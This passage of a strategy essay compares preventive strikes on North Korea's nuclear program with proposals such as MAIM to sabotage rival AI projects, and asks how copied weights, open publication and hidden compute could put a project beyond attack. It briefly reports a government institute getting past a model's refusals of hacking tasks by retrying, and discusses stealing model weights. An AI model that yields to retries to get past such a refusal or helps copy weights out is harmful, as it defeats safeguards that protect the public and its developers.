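These raids also came at a stage when it was hardest for the attacker to claim an immediate threat. North Korea was at that stage in the late 1980s, with one small reactor and no separated plutonium. By 1994, when the case for a strike looked urgent, North Korea may already have had plutonium hidden elsewhere.

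China before its first test is a closer parallel to North Korea. President Kennedy seriously considered using force against China's nuclear program, and the options included tactical nuclear weapons and sabotage by Taiwanese agents. The United States decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Even after that test, the Soviet Union seriously considered hitting Chinese nuclear sites during a border crisis in 1969, but it did not attack.

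China later became a protector itself. In *Seeking the Bomb*, Narang sorts the ways states pursue nuclear weapons into hedging, sprinting, hiding and sheltered pursuit. A hedger keeps the technology within reach without building a weapon. A sheltered pursuer relies on a great power that can discourage attacks. Narang found that ten states tried hiding and only South Africa succeeded, according to a 2024 review from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University.

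North Korea hid parts of its program and also had diplomatic protection from China, which could veto sanctions and was reluctant to support them. There is less evidence that this protection prevented a strike. In their accounts of 1994, Perry and Ashton Carter worry mostly about the danger to Seoul and American troops. Fear of Chinese intervention would have mattered more if the United States had planned an invasion, as it did in 1950.

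### The arithmetic of disarming

Disarming North Korea now would require destroying every warhead, and the chance of success falls quickly as the number of warheads rises. If an attack destroys each warhead with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all n is pⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | 2 warheads | 20 warheads | 60 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 1% | almost 0 |
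| 95% | 90% | 36% | 5% |
| 99% | 98% | 82% | 55% |

If an attack on sixty warheads had a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, it would miss three on average. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all sixty, the attacker would need about a 99.8 percent chance of destroying each one.

The independence assumption ignores that one cause can make many strikes fail together. If all sixty warheads were in one tunnel and the attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying it, the attack would destroy either every warhead or none. On average, three would still survive. Real failures probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence. A warning could put dozens of launchers on the road at once, and one wrong estimate of a bunker's depth could make every attack on bunkers of that type fail.

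The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows where every warhead is. If even one storage site remains undiscovered, the chance of complete success is zero, however accurate the bombs are. The plutonium that North Korea might have hidden posed the same problem in 1994.

A surviving warhead might not reach a city, because its missile could fail, missile defenses could intercept it, or the crew could decide not to fire. These possibilities lower the expected damage, but a president who started the war would have to rely on them.

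### When a strike is worth the risk

A strike is worth it only if

P × H > W × D

where P is the chance that it succeeds for good, H is the harm that success would avert, W is the chance that the target retaliates with a war, and D is the harm the war would do. The right-hand side is the expected cost of retaliation. For simplicity the rule leaves out the cost of the strike itself.

Counting harm in deaths makes the rule easier to apply, although it leaves out a great deal. If a North Korean arsenal had a 10 percent chance of one day leading to the nuclear attack on Seoul and Tokyo that Zagurek described, with 2.1 million dead, preventing the arsenal would avert 210,000 deaths on average. For deaths in a war, the calculation uses the million attributed to General Luck for 1994 and 2006, and Zagurek's figure for 2017. The other values are guesses to illustrate the rule.

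| Strike | Illustrative chance of lasting success | Deaths averted on average | Deaths if war follows | Chance of war above which the strike isn't worth it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon, 1994 | 50% | 105,000 | 1 million | about 10% |
| Yongbyon after the first test, 2006 | 10% | 21,000 | 1 million | about 2% |
| All known nuclear sites, 2017 | 5% | 10,500 | 2.1 million | 0.5% |

The 50 percent estimate for 1994 allows for the possibility that North Korea had hidden plutonium or would rebuild. By 2006, North Korea had moved the plutonium for most of its bombs out of the buildings that an air force could hit. The 5 percent estimate for 2017 comes from the sixty-warhead calculation and is probably too high, because that calculation assumes the attacker knew where all the warheads were.

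On these numbers, the decision in 1994 depended on how likely a war was, and Perry and Ashton Carter disagreed about how much risk to accept. A strike would have been justified if the chance of all-out war was 5 percent but not if it was 20 percent, and either estimate would have been reasonable. In 2017 a strike would have been a mistake even if the chance of war was 1 percent.

The limits are higher for anyone who thinks the arsenal is more dangerous. If it has a 50 percent chance of leading to that nuclear attack, they rise to roughly 50 percent in 1994, 10 percent in 2006 and 2.5 percent in 2017. A strike in 1994 would then look attractive even to someone who shared most of Perry's fears. The case for a strike in 2017 would still be poor, because few people could have been confident that North Korea would hold back after an attempt to destroy its whole arsenal.

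The rule also has to compare a strike with a deal. If a deal could have averted half as many deaths as a strike without risking a war, only the other half should count in the strike's favor, and the acceptable chance of war in 1994 falls from about 10 percent to about 5. Clinton's advisers did not know in early June that Kim Il Sung was about to offer Carter a freeze. Once he did, waiting to see whether the freeze held was better than striking under almost any estimates of the deaths and the chance of war.

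Most of the dead in a war would have been Korean, while Washington hoped to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons around the world. The South Korean government therefore had reason to give more weight to the harm of a war than an American president did, even if they agreed on the odds.

The 2006 missile proposal and the bloody nose don't fit in the table because neither was meant to disarm North Korea. Carter and Perry's target mattered much less than the arsenal, so their plan made sense only if they were right that the chance of war was tiny. A bloody nose would have worked only if Kim changed his policy. *Threading the Needle*, a 2025 article on conventional threats between nuclear powers, argues that such coercion can succeed but that opportunities for it should be rare. The attacker has to achieve something militarily while holding back enough to avoid escalation, and the target can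 make that harder by threatening to use nuclear weapons early. North Korea's 2022 law includes a threat of that kind.

### Several closing dates

Different military options closed at different times. A strike certain to keep North Korea from ever having a bomb had to come before the country first reprocessed spent fuel, probably in 1989. Other governments learned of the reprocessing too late to prevent it, so the opportunity passed without any of them deciding to give it up.

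Keeping North Korea to one or two bombs remained possible for much longer, until it reprocessed the fuel from the pond in the first half of 2003. If the point of no return is the stage after which no outside government would accept the consequences of removing a capability by force, June 2003 is the best date for it. After that, only an invasion could have disarmed North Korea, and no American administration showed any willingness to launch one.

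The October 2006 test made this harder to deny but did not cause it. Bombing Yongbyon could still have limited the arsenal, but less so once North Korea had centrifuges, because another enrichment plant might be anywhere. In August 2017, before North Korea tested its hydrogen bomb, *Bombs over Pyongyang?* (Jackson and Rapp-Hooper, 2017), a podcast on the dangers of a preventive attack, already had the subtitle "The Window's Already Closed".

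The threat of conventional retaliation had already done much to close the military option by 1994. It was enough to make Perry hold back that year, when North Korea probably had no working weapon. South Korea's fear of war came from North Korea's artillery and the memory of the Korean War, and had little to do with plutonium.

Experienced policymakers who knew about the artillery near Seoul still considered an attack. Perry kept the plan in reserve, and Fuhrmann quotes him as saying that officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop" the program. Ashton Carter thought the strike was worth the risk. Scowcroft and Kanter wanted to threaten one publicly, and McCain was still calling it a last resort in 2003. The threat of conventional retaliation made force a last resort, and the long delay that followed gave North Korea time to move the plutonium, which closed the option for good.

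The opposing reading is that the strike was feasible in 1994 and American officials declined it. On this view, only their decision closed the option, and saying that the option closed makes a choice look like a necessity. Good evidence supports this view. The planners were confident that they could safely destroy Yongbyon, which held the fuel for the next several bombs. Israel's wars with Iran also show that a determined attacker may accept heavy retaliation.

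This view is right about the buildings, as far as outsiders can tell from the planners' accounts. But it oversimplifies the decision, because the sanctions campaign ended before anyone had to ask Clinton to order a strike, and it leaves out the plutonium that the bombs would have missed.

The decision not to strike in June 1994 also did not let the arsenal grow. Hecker and Serbin count no North Korean weapons in 2001 and close to fifty some twenty years later, and they blame the increase largely on diplomatic openings that Washington missed. For the first eight years, the freeze prevented that growth and the fuel stayed where American aircraft could hit it, though a supporter of the 1994 strike could cite the same figures to show what bombing would have prevented. The damaging failure came in early 2003, when the inspectors had left, the fuel was on its way to the reprocessing plant, and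 the Bush administration did not attack and held no talks until late April.

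## The proposal to stop rival AI projects by sabotage

North Korea moved its plutonium out of reach while other governments were still debating how to respond. Some strategists expect governments to act sooner against a rival that tries to build superintelligence. The targets would be its data centers, the buildings full of processors where companies train and run AI models.

The best-known version of this idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI on its own, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds.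 A state that expects this has less reason to try.

### Why a data center could look like a reactor

The argument starts from the possibility that AI systems will be able to do the work of improving AI. A developer could then run thousands of them around the clock, and a small lead might become a very large one. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the proposal's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might undermine nuclear deterrence. If they are right, an arsenal like North Korea's might no longer protect its owner.

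Rivals could not rely on the leader's promise to use this power peacefully, which is the commitment problem Fearon describes. Hendrycks and Khoja add a second fear, that the leader might lose control of its AI and endanger even its allies. The North Korean case has no close equivalent, since a stored warhead does nothing until somebody uses it.

Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons for thinking sabotage is easy. The most advanced AI models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, so a well-resourced state can find out what they are doing. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could interrupt it for months or years. A company could fix these weaknesses, but the time and money required would slow it down relative to its competitors.

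The proposal predicts that states would escalate in steps, from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, explains that gradual escalation gives the target chances to back down. It also lets the attacker, who doesn't know what will be enough, try milder measures first.

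The name MAIM plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. The superpowers threatened to retaliate, but under MAIM a state attacks before its rival has finished its AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear program and call both preemption. Prevention is the better word, because the rival doesn't yet have the capability. They wrote in September 2025, before the second attack on Iran, which also failed to remove the country's enriched uranium.

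### Data centers under attack in 2026

When Hendrycks and colleagues published their paper, no confirmed military attack on a large commercial cloud company was known. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* dates the first to March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that the industry's fences, guards and cameras are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that banking and payment services failed. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and said that Amazon supported the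 American military.

A Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, found in September that the facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline. Amazon had restored five computing services at each, but more than 130 at one and 140 at the other remained disrupted. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon also gave up that month on recovering data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones. Amazon said most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copies.

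Russia and Ukraine began hitting each other's data centers that autumn. On September 23 a Russian attack destroyed a Kyiv data center belonging to the web hosting company MiroHost. Only about one customer in twenty lost service, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to a *Scientific American* article that Interfax-Ukraine translated. On October 19 a ballistic missile destroyed the equipment at another Ukrainian site, whose owner said it could not restore operations (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026)). Russia's defense ministry announced another strike, in Dnipro, on December 2, and said Ukraine had used the site to process satellite images, according to the Russian technology outlet CNews.

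The Ukrainian strikes on Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, are the closest so far to an attack on a state's AI capacity. A Ukrainian drone maker said its drones had disabled several modules of Yandex's biggest data center, which is designed for 63 megawatts (Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026)). Ukrainian drones struck three Yandex sites that October. The sites housed supercomputers with American Nvidia chips, which Russia has struggled to obtain since 2022. Mint's *Decoded* describes the strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian facilities and calls their long-term effect on Russian AI uncertain.

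These attacks support the claim that data centers are easy to hit. AI data centers also tend to be much larger than the ones in the Gulf, and each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion by the Journal's estimate. But the attackers struck nearby countries during existing wars, and none said they were trying to slow a rival's AI research. China would have to strike across the Pacific to hit most American data centers.

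The effect on a well-funded AI project is also hard to predict from these cases. Customers recovered quickly because they could move their work to other buildings, and a company with several large sites could move some of its AI research too. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, so it could replace three damaged sites. Yandex will find that harder because Russia has trouble buying the chips. An attacker could therefore do more lasting harm to a country that is already behind than to the leader it fears.

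### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that the threat of sabotage is already the default between powerful countries, and that governments should strengthen it. Either claim could be true without the other, because whether states would sabotage one another's projects is a separate question from whether they should.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the two. Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, and for simplicity he assumes that the United States leads and China tries to stop it. He breaks the prediction into three premises:

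1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects, and the attacks delay them by at least six months.
3. If both of those hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

He gives the first premise a probability of about 70 percent, and each of the other two about 60 percent if the premises before it hold. The probability that all three hold is therefore 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. The chances of the other outcomes can be calculated from the same figures.

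| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects to, but causes no six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| Attacks cause the delay and the United States doesn't back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| Attacks cause the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

The third row is the dangerous one. Delaney estimates that if China attacks successfully, there is a 40 percent chance that the United States keeps going, which could mean retaliation and war. His figures are personal judgments. If each were 10 points lower, the chance of the last outcome would fall to 15 percent, and if each were 10 points higher, it would rise to 39 percent.

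Delaney treats whether to encourage the threat as a separate question and compares three futures to answer it. In one, sabotage leads to nuclear war. In another, it pushes the two countries into a long joint slowdown, which gives researchers more time to learn how to control superintelligence. In the third, China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. Someone who thinks controlling superintelligence is nearly impossible without a pause might accept some risk of war to get one, but someone who expects a war to be catastrophic and the control problem to be manageable would not.

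The two views lead to opposite policies. A government that wanted the threat of sabotage to work would build data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid making its AI companies too hard to spy on. A government that preferred to race would harden its data centers and promise severe retaliation. Under the first policy, a country would deliberately leave its most valuable technology exposed, and it is hard to imagine an American president defending that in public.

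### Seeing what a rival is doing

A state has to know when to attack, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that it often won't. Spies and satellites can track chips and data centers, but progress also depends on better algorithms and training methods, which are much harder to see from outside. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost far less than American ones. A nervous rival might also bomb a country that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service. Spying on a project to judge its progress looks much like spying to steal its secrets.

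Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. They want states to agree on ways to verify where chips are and to inspect data centers with the help of AI. Until such arrangements exist, they expect governments to rely on spying.

Arnold's argument is stronger, at least for now. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that their proposal doesn't create the problem, but a policy of timely attacks is more vulnerable to it than most. American intelligence made both kinds of mistake about North Korea, missing its first reprocessing and wrongly suspecting the empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri. Inspectors corrected the second mistake by visiting the site, but an attack on the wrong data center would be harder to undo.

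### A line that nobody has drawn

Even with good intelligence, a government would have to decide how much progress is too much. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with the Cold War, when a launched missile was an unmistakable signal. AI improves gradually, so a state could move toward superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. MIRI adds that a model built for ordinary programming is also likely to be better at AI research, and that developers can improve a model considerably after training it.

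Hendrycks and Khoja think disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation of AI without human help. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. A state could also use milder sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far.

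Vague threats can deter a single act, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, but the automation of research is gradual. Anthropic or OpenAI could hand over a little more of the work to AI each month, and no single month's change would clearly trigger the threat. MIRI also argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but a state needs those inspections to know when its threat should apply.

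Drawing a clear line would not be enough either. The United States repeatedly said it would not tolerate a North Korean bomb, and North Korea built one anyway.

### How much time an attack buys

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, affected perhaps 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In war games about AI that MIRI's analyst has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other covertly, and both continue, but more slowly. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also pointed out that a state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it may as well keep going and hope that the attack fails.

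Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the proposal is useful even against a rival who won't stop. The rival would have to spend money on protection, and it might avoid the riskiest methods if those were the ones most likely to provoke an attack. They see the threat as a stopgap for some years, until states can agree on verification. Delaney adds that an attacker might corrupt a rival's models, or just claim to have done so, and leave the rival afraid to use them for anything important.

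The value of a delay depends on what the attacker wants. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is about six months behind the United States. If China wanted only to avoid falling further behind, one attack that cost American developers six months could erase the gap. If it wanted to prevent superintelligence altogether because nobody could control it, a six-month delay would achieve very little, and it would have to attack repeatedly. The United States and Israel face the same problem with Iran's enrichment plants, although Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

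Whether a project could protect itself so well that even repeated attacks failed is a further question.

### Attacking a nuclear power

Wildeford and Delaney think the risk of war would deter the attacker too. In 2018 the first Trump administration said that it might respond to some very damaging attacks on the United States with nuclear weapons, and they read this as covering cyberattacks. A missile strike on an American data center would be even more provocative. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

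Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state bidding for total dominance is the aggressor and that sabotaging its project would be self-defense. They expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They argue that a race without agreed steps would be more dangerous, because frightened states might go straight to war.

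North Korea's history gives little reason for confidence that a state would take this risk. Trump's advisers debated striking North Korea in 2017, and the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, but neither government went ahead. Ukraine's attacks on Russia are some evidence on the other side. Ukraine has bombed data centers and missile facilities inside Russia, which has thousands of nuclear weapons, and Russia has not answered with a nuclear strike. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival. Delaney similarly argues that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already at war over Taiwan.

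Sabotage between nuclear powers is therefore most likely to take its mildest form. States already carry out cyberattacks on one another, and a covert attack lets both governments avoid a public confrontation. But MIRI expects mild attacks to achieve the least. An attacker that wanted to be sure of stopping a project would have to use methods much closer to war.

### A lead of a few months

Wildeford and Delaney also question whether any country will get far enough ahead to frighten the others into attacking. From 2022 to 2025 American developers kept only a modest lead. China could probably catch up by stealing an American model's weights, the file that makes up the trained system. A country with well-protected nuclear weapons might feel safe even without the best AI.

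Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research would change this, because a lead of a few months could be worth far more once progress sped up. A defender of the paper, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, accepted that rivals would have less reason to attack if they were confident the gap would stay small. The commenter suggested that stealing a model's weights is a kind of maiming attack, since it reduces the leader's advantage.

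That is a significant concession, because theft is safer than bombing and gives the thief something useful. A state that can steal its rival's best model every few months has little reason to attack a data center. As Delaney notes, the thief may lack the computing power to run the model on the same scale, so theft would not fully close the gap. Better security could make things worse, because a state that can no longer steal or see its rival's models has more reason to fear them.

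### Treaties enforced by air strikes

Others want to use force to uphold an agreement that most countries have signed, rather than let each state decide when to attack. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, called in *Time* magazine for an international moratorium on developing more advanced AI. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement violated the moratorium, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

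Yudkowsky's proposal also applied to nuclear powers. He wrote that allied nuclear countries should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs, and that governments should put preventing human extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He took this position because he expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone.

How reasonable this sounds depends almost entirely on that expectation. The rule for the strike on Yongbyon, P × H > W × D, shows why. Suppose a strike has a 50 percent chance of stopping superintelligence for good, and superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people. The strike then averts 2 billion deaths on average, and would be worth it even if it were certain to cause a nuclear war that killed a billion. If the strike instead has a 10 percent chance of lasting success and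 superintelligence a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the strike averts 8 million deaths on average and is worth it only if the chance of that war is below 0.8 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, but two people who accept the same rule could disagree about whether to strike the same data center.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think that treaties would fail without a threat of force behind them. MIRI accepts that states need some way to enforce limits, but wants to draw the lines much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centers. These activities are easier to detect than the automation of research, and a violation at that stage would leave more time to respond by other means. But countries would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, perhaps for a long time.

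The NPT is a discouraging precedent for enforcing an AI treaty. When North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, the Security Council expressed concern but took no further action for three years. The Council's five permanent members all have nuclear weapons and can veto any resolution. Two of them, the United States and China, lead in AI. If an AI treaty relied on the Council for enforcement, the Council could authorize force against a small country but not against the United States or China. The signatories could act without the Council, but attacking either country would carry the risk of retaliation that has so far protected North Korea.

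Some of MAIM's critics want to make attacks on AI projects less tempting. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China rely on restraint, mutual assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the Cold War developments that stabilized the superpowers' nuclear rivalry. They want to make the American AI industry more resilient, both to discourage conflict over AI and to let the industry's research continue. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see some kinds of hardening as a drastic escalation.

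Resilience eases the fear of being dominated, since a country that can withstand a rival's first advantage has less reason to panic. It does less to ease the fear that somebody will lose control of a superintelligence. A country that believed Yudkowsky would not be reassured by its rival's data centers being able to survive an attack.

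## Whether an AI project can become unstoppable

A missile strike on a data center destroys processors, power equipment and a building. An AI project can survive this if its owner has what it needs elsewhere, as North Korea did once its plutonium had left the reprocessing plant. The project needs a trained model, people who know how to build a better one, and enough compute to run the model and train its successor. Each of these could move beyond an attacker's reach at a different time.

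An attack stops a project if the owner never reaches the capability the attacker fears, and slows it if the owner gets there later. Suppose each attack delays the project by six months. A rival that attacks once a year halves the project's pace, but to prevent any progress it has to attack every six months for as long as the owner keeps rebuilding.

### Copying the weights

A model's weights are numbers, also called parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a pocket-sized drive and can also be sent over a network.

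| Connection speed | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years |

The example is close to real models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), a little over half a byte per parameter, because Moonshot stores the weights in a compressed 4-bit format.

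The slow transfer speeds in the table matter for security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting AI models, recommends hardware that caps the traffic leaving the part of a data center that holds the weights, so that a thief would need an impractically long time to get the file out, even if nobody noticed the theft. The cap works only if the model is much larger than the answers that have to leave the building. It also doesn't stop the owner from authorizing a copy and storing it in another city. An attacker should therefore assume that a backup exists from the day training ends.

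An air strike on the developer's main site would destroy the chips there but not copies of the model stored elsewhere. The closest parallel is June 2003, by which time North Korea had turned 50 tonnes of spent fuel into less than two liters of plutonium. But the reprocessing took almost six months in a building that satellites could observe, whereas copying a model takes an afternoon and would not be visible to satellites.

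A copied model is less useful than hidden plutonium because it does nothing without computing power. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla report whose suggested setup for Kimi K3 uses 64 or more accelerators, the specialized processors that run AI models. Another recommended setup uses at least eight of Nvidia's most powerful accelerators. If each accelerator draws about two kilowatts with its cooling, 64 of them draw roughly 130 kilowatts. A one-gigawatt site could power about 500,000, enough for nearly 8,000 such setups. A state that lost the site but kept a copy of the model and a few hundred accelerators could run it at only a tiny fraction of the previous scale.

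The saved copy also becomes outdated as other developers improve their models. An attack is therefore too late to stop what the current model can do, but it may still be in time to stop the next one.

### Publishing the weights

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, describes the resulting risk of misuse as irreversible. Users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them where nobody is watching. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI got around the refusals by trying again a few times.

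Open models trail the best closed ones by several months. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open model on December 3, 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

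Other measurements give similar or longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average since January 2026 at four months, up from three in its estimate covering earlier models. Mozilla's report gives 4.4 months, but Mozilla campaigns for open models, and one of its executives called the report partly advocacy.

Open models are further behind at hacking. AISI found in the summer of 2026 that they trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model at hacking in October 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged an earlier GLM model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

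The true gap may be larger than these figures suggest. *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Raschka adds that companies may reach a score privately before they release the model. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, partly because American companies have made it harder to train other models on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. Several Chinese developers deny that they depend on distillation.

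A lag of three to nine months limits what a strike on the leading company could achieve. If the followers can advance on their own, the public would have an equally capable model within months of the attack. If they depend on distillation, they would slow down, and the strike would cause a longer delay. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the followers depend on distillation.

The closest parallel in North Korea's program to publishing a model is selling weapons or material to others, which Bush warned against on the day of the 2006 test. But a published model doesn't give its developer an advantage over rivals, since they can run it too, and a rival with more chips can run more copies. A government that fears domination by another state therefore has little reason to bomb a company that gives its best model away. Governments that fear terrorists, or fear that nobody can control a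 superintelligence, would see publication as the worst case, and bombing the developer afterward wouldn't remove the copies others already had.

### Spreading the methods

A state that loses its model can train another one if its researchers know how, and better methods have greatly reduced the compute they need. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The model scored 148 on Epoch's general index of AI capability. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scored 147 but took an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁶ operations, about 86 times as many.

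Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap. But even if the estimate for Grok is five times too high, Moonshot used only about a seventeenth as much compute. GPT-4, the best model of early 2023, took over three times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored 126. The comparison shows that a follower can reach a given level with far less compute than the leaders recently needed, though some of the reduction may come from distillation rather than better methods.

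Bombing can do little to remove knowledge of how to build AI. Delaney lists frequent assassinations of leading researchers among the things China might do to American AI projects, but AI methods are probably too widely known for killings to erase them. An article on superintelligence from the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy, notes that the scientists who built the first American and Soviet bombs worked in isolation, while much recent AI progress came from models that companies shared openly.

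The AI case resembles that of Iran after the 2025 strikes, when the expertise survived but the enrichment plants did not. Just as Iran still needed centrifuges to enrich uranium, AI researchers need chips to train a model. The spread of AI methods matters mainly because it reduces the number of chips a state has to hide.

### Hiding the compute

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an American government project in a desert compound, "easily observed by satellite and vulnerable to preemptive attack". Like Yongbyon in 1994, such a project would have everything important at one known site.

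The table gives a rough estimate of how much a state would need to conceal. It assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is plausible for a recent chip, and draws two kilowatts, including cooling. The operation counts are Epoch's, and those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Task | Operations | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Kimi K2.5 in 100 days | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | about 670 | 1.3 megawatts |
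| Training GPT-5 in 100 days | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | about 7,600 | 15 megawatts |
| Training Grok 4 in 100 days | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | about 58,000 | 116 megawatts |
| Running Kimi K3 | continuous | 64 | 0.13 megawatts |

A building with 670 chips would look like any small factory, as North Korea's centrifuge halls did until Hecker saw them in 2010. A site with 58,000 chips is much harder to hide because it needs as much power as a town and has to get rid of the heat. The table also leaves out the experiments before a training run, which can take more compute than the run itself.

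Dispersal is therefore easier for a follower than for the leader. With good methods, a state could secretly train a model close to what the best companies had six months earlier. But rivals usually worry most about the leader, whose projects need the big sites.

That could change. Companies put the chips that train a model in the same place because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but researchers are working on ways to spread training over distant sites. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that such progress, together with better algorithms and hardware, will eventually make big data centers unnecessary even for advancing the frontier. If so, the threat to attack them would work only for a time. Delaney thinks attacks might also push the United States to move its research underground or spread it out, though it would lose some of its lead by doing so.

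A state that hides its AI chips, like one that hides its centrifuges, still depends on the seller's government if it has to import them. In 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centers elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reported that Z.ai, a Chinese company, then delayed new models because it had less access to advanced chips, which suggests the rules slowed it without any use of force.

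An attacker could also disable chips without finding them. A nuclear weapon that explodes high in the atmosphere produces a pulse that damages electronics over a huge area, and Delaney thinks a few such explosions could set American AI development back by years. But that would be a nuclear attack on the whole country, so the consequences would be unacceptable by any standard.

A state with hidden compute and a copy of the weights would come closest to North Korea's position after 2003. It could keep working after losing every site an attacker knew about. Either one alone would help much less, because the weights are useless without chips and the chips would need months to train a replacement model.

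### Automated research

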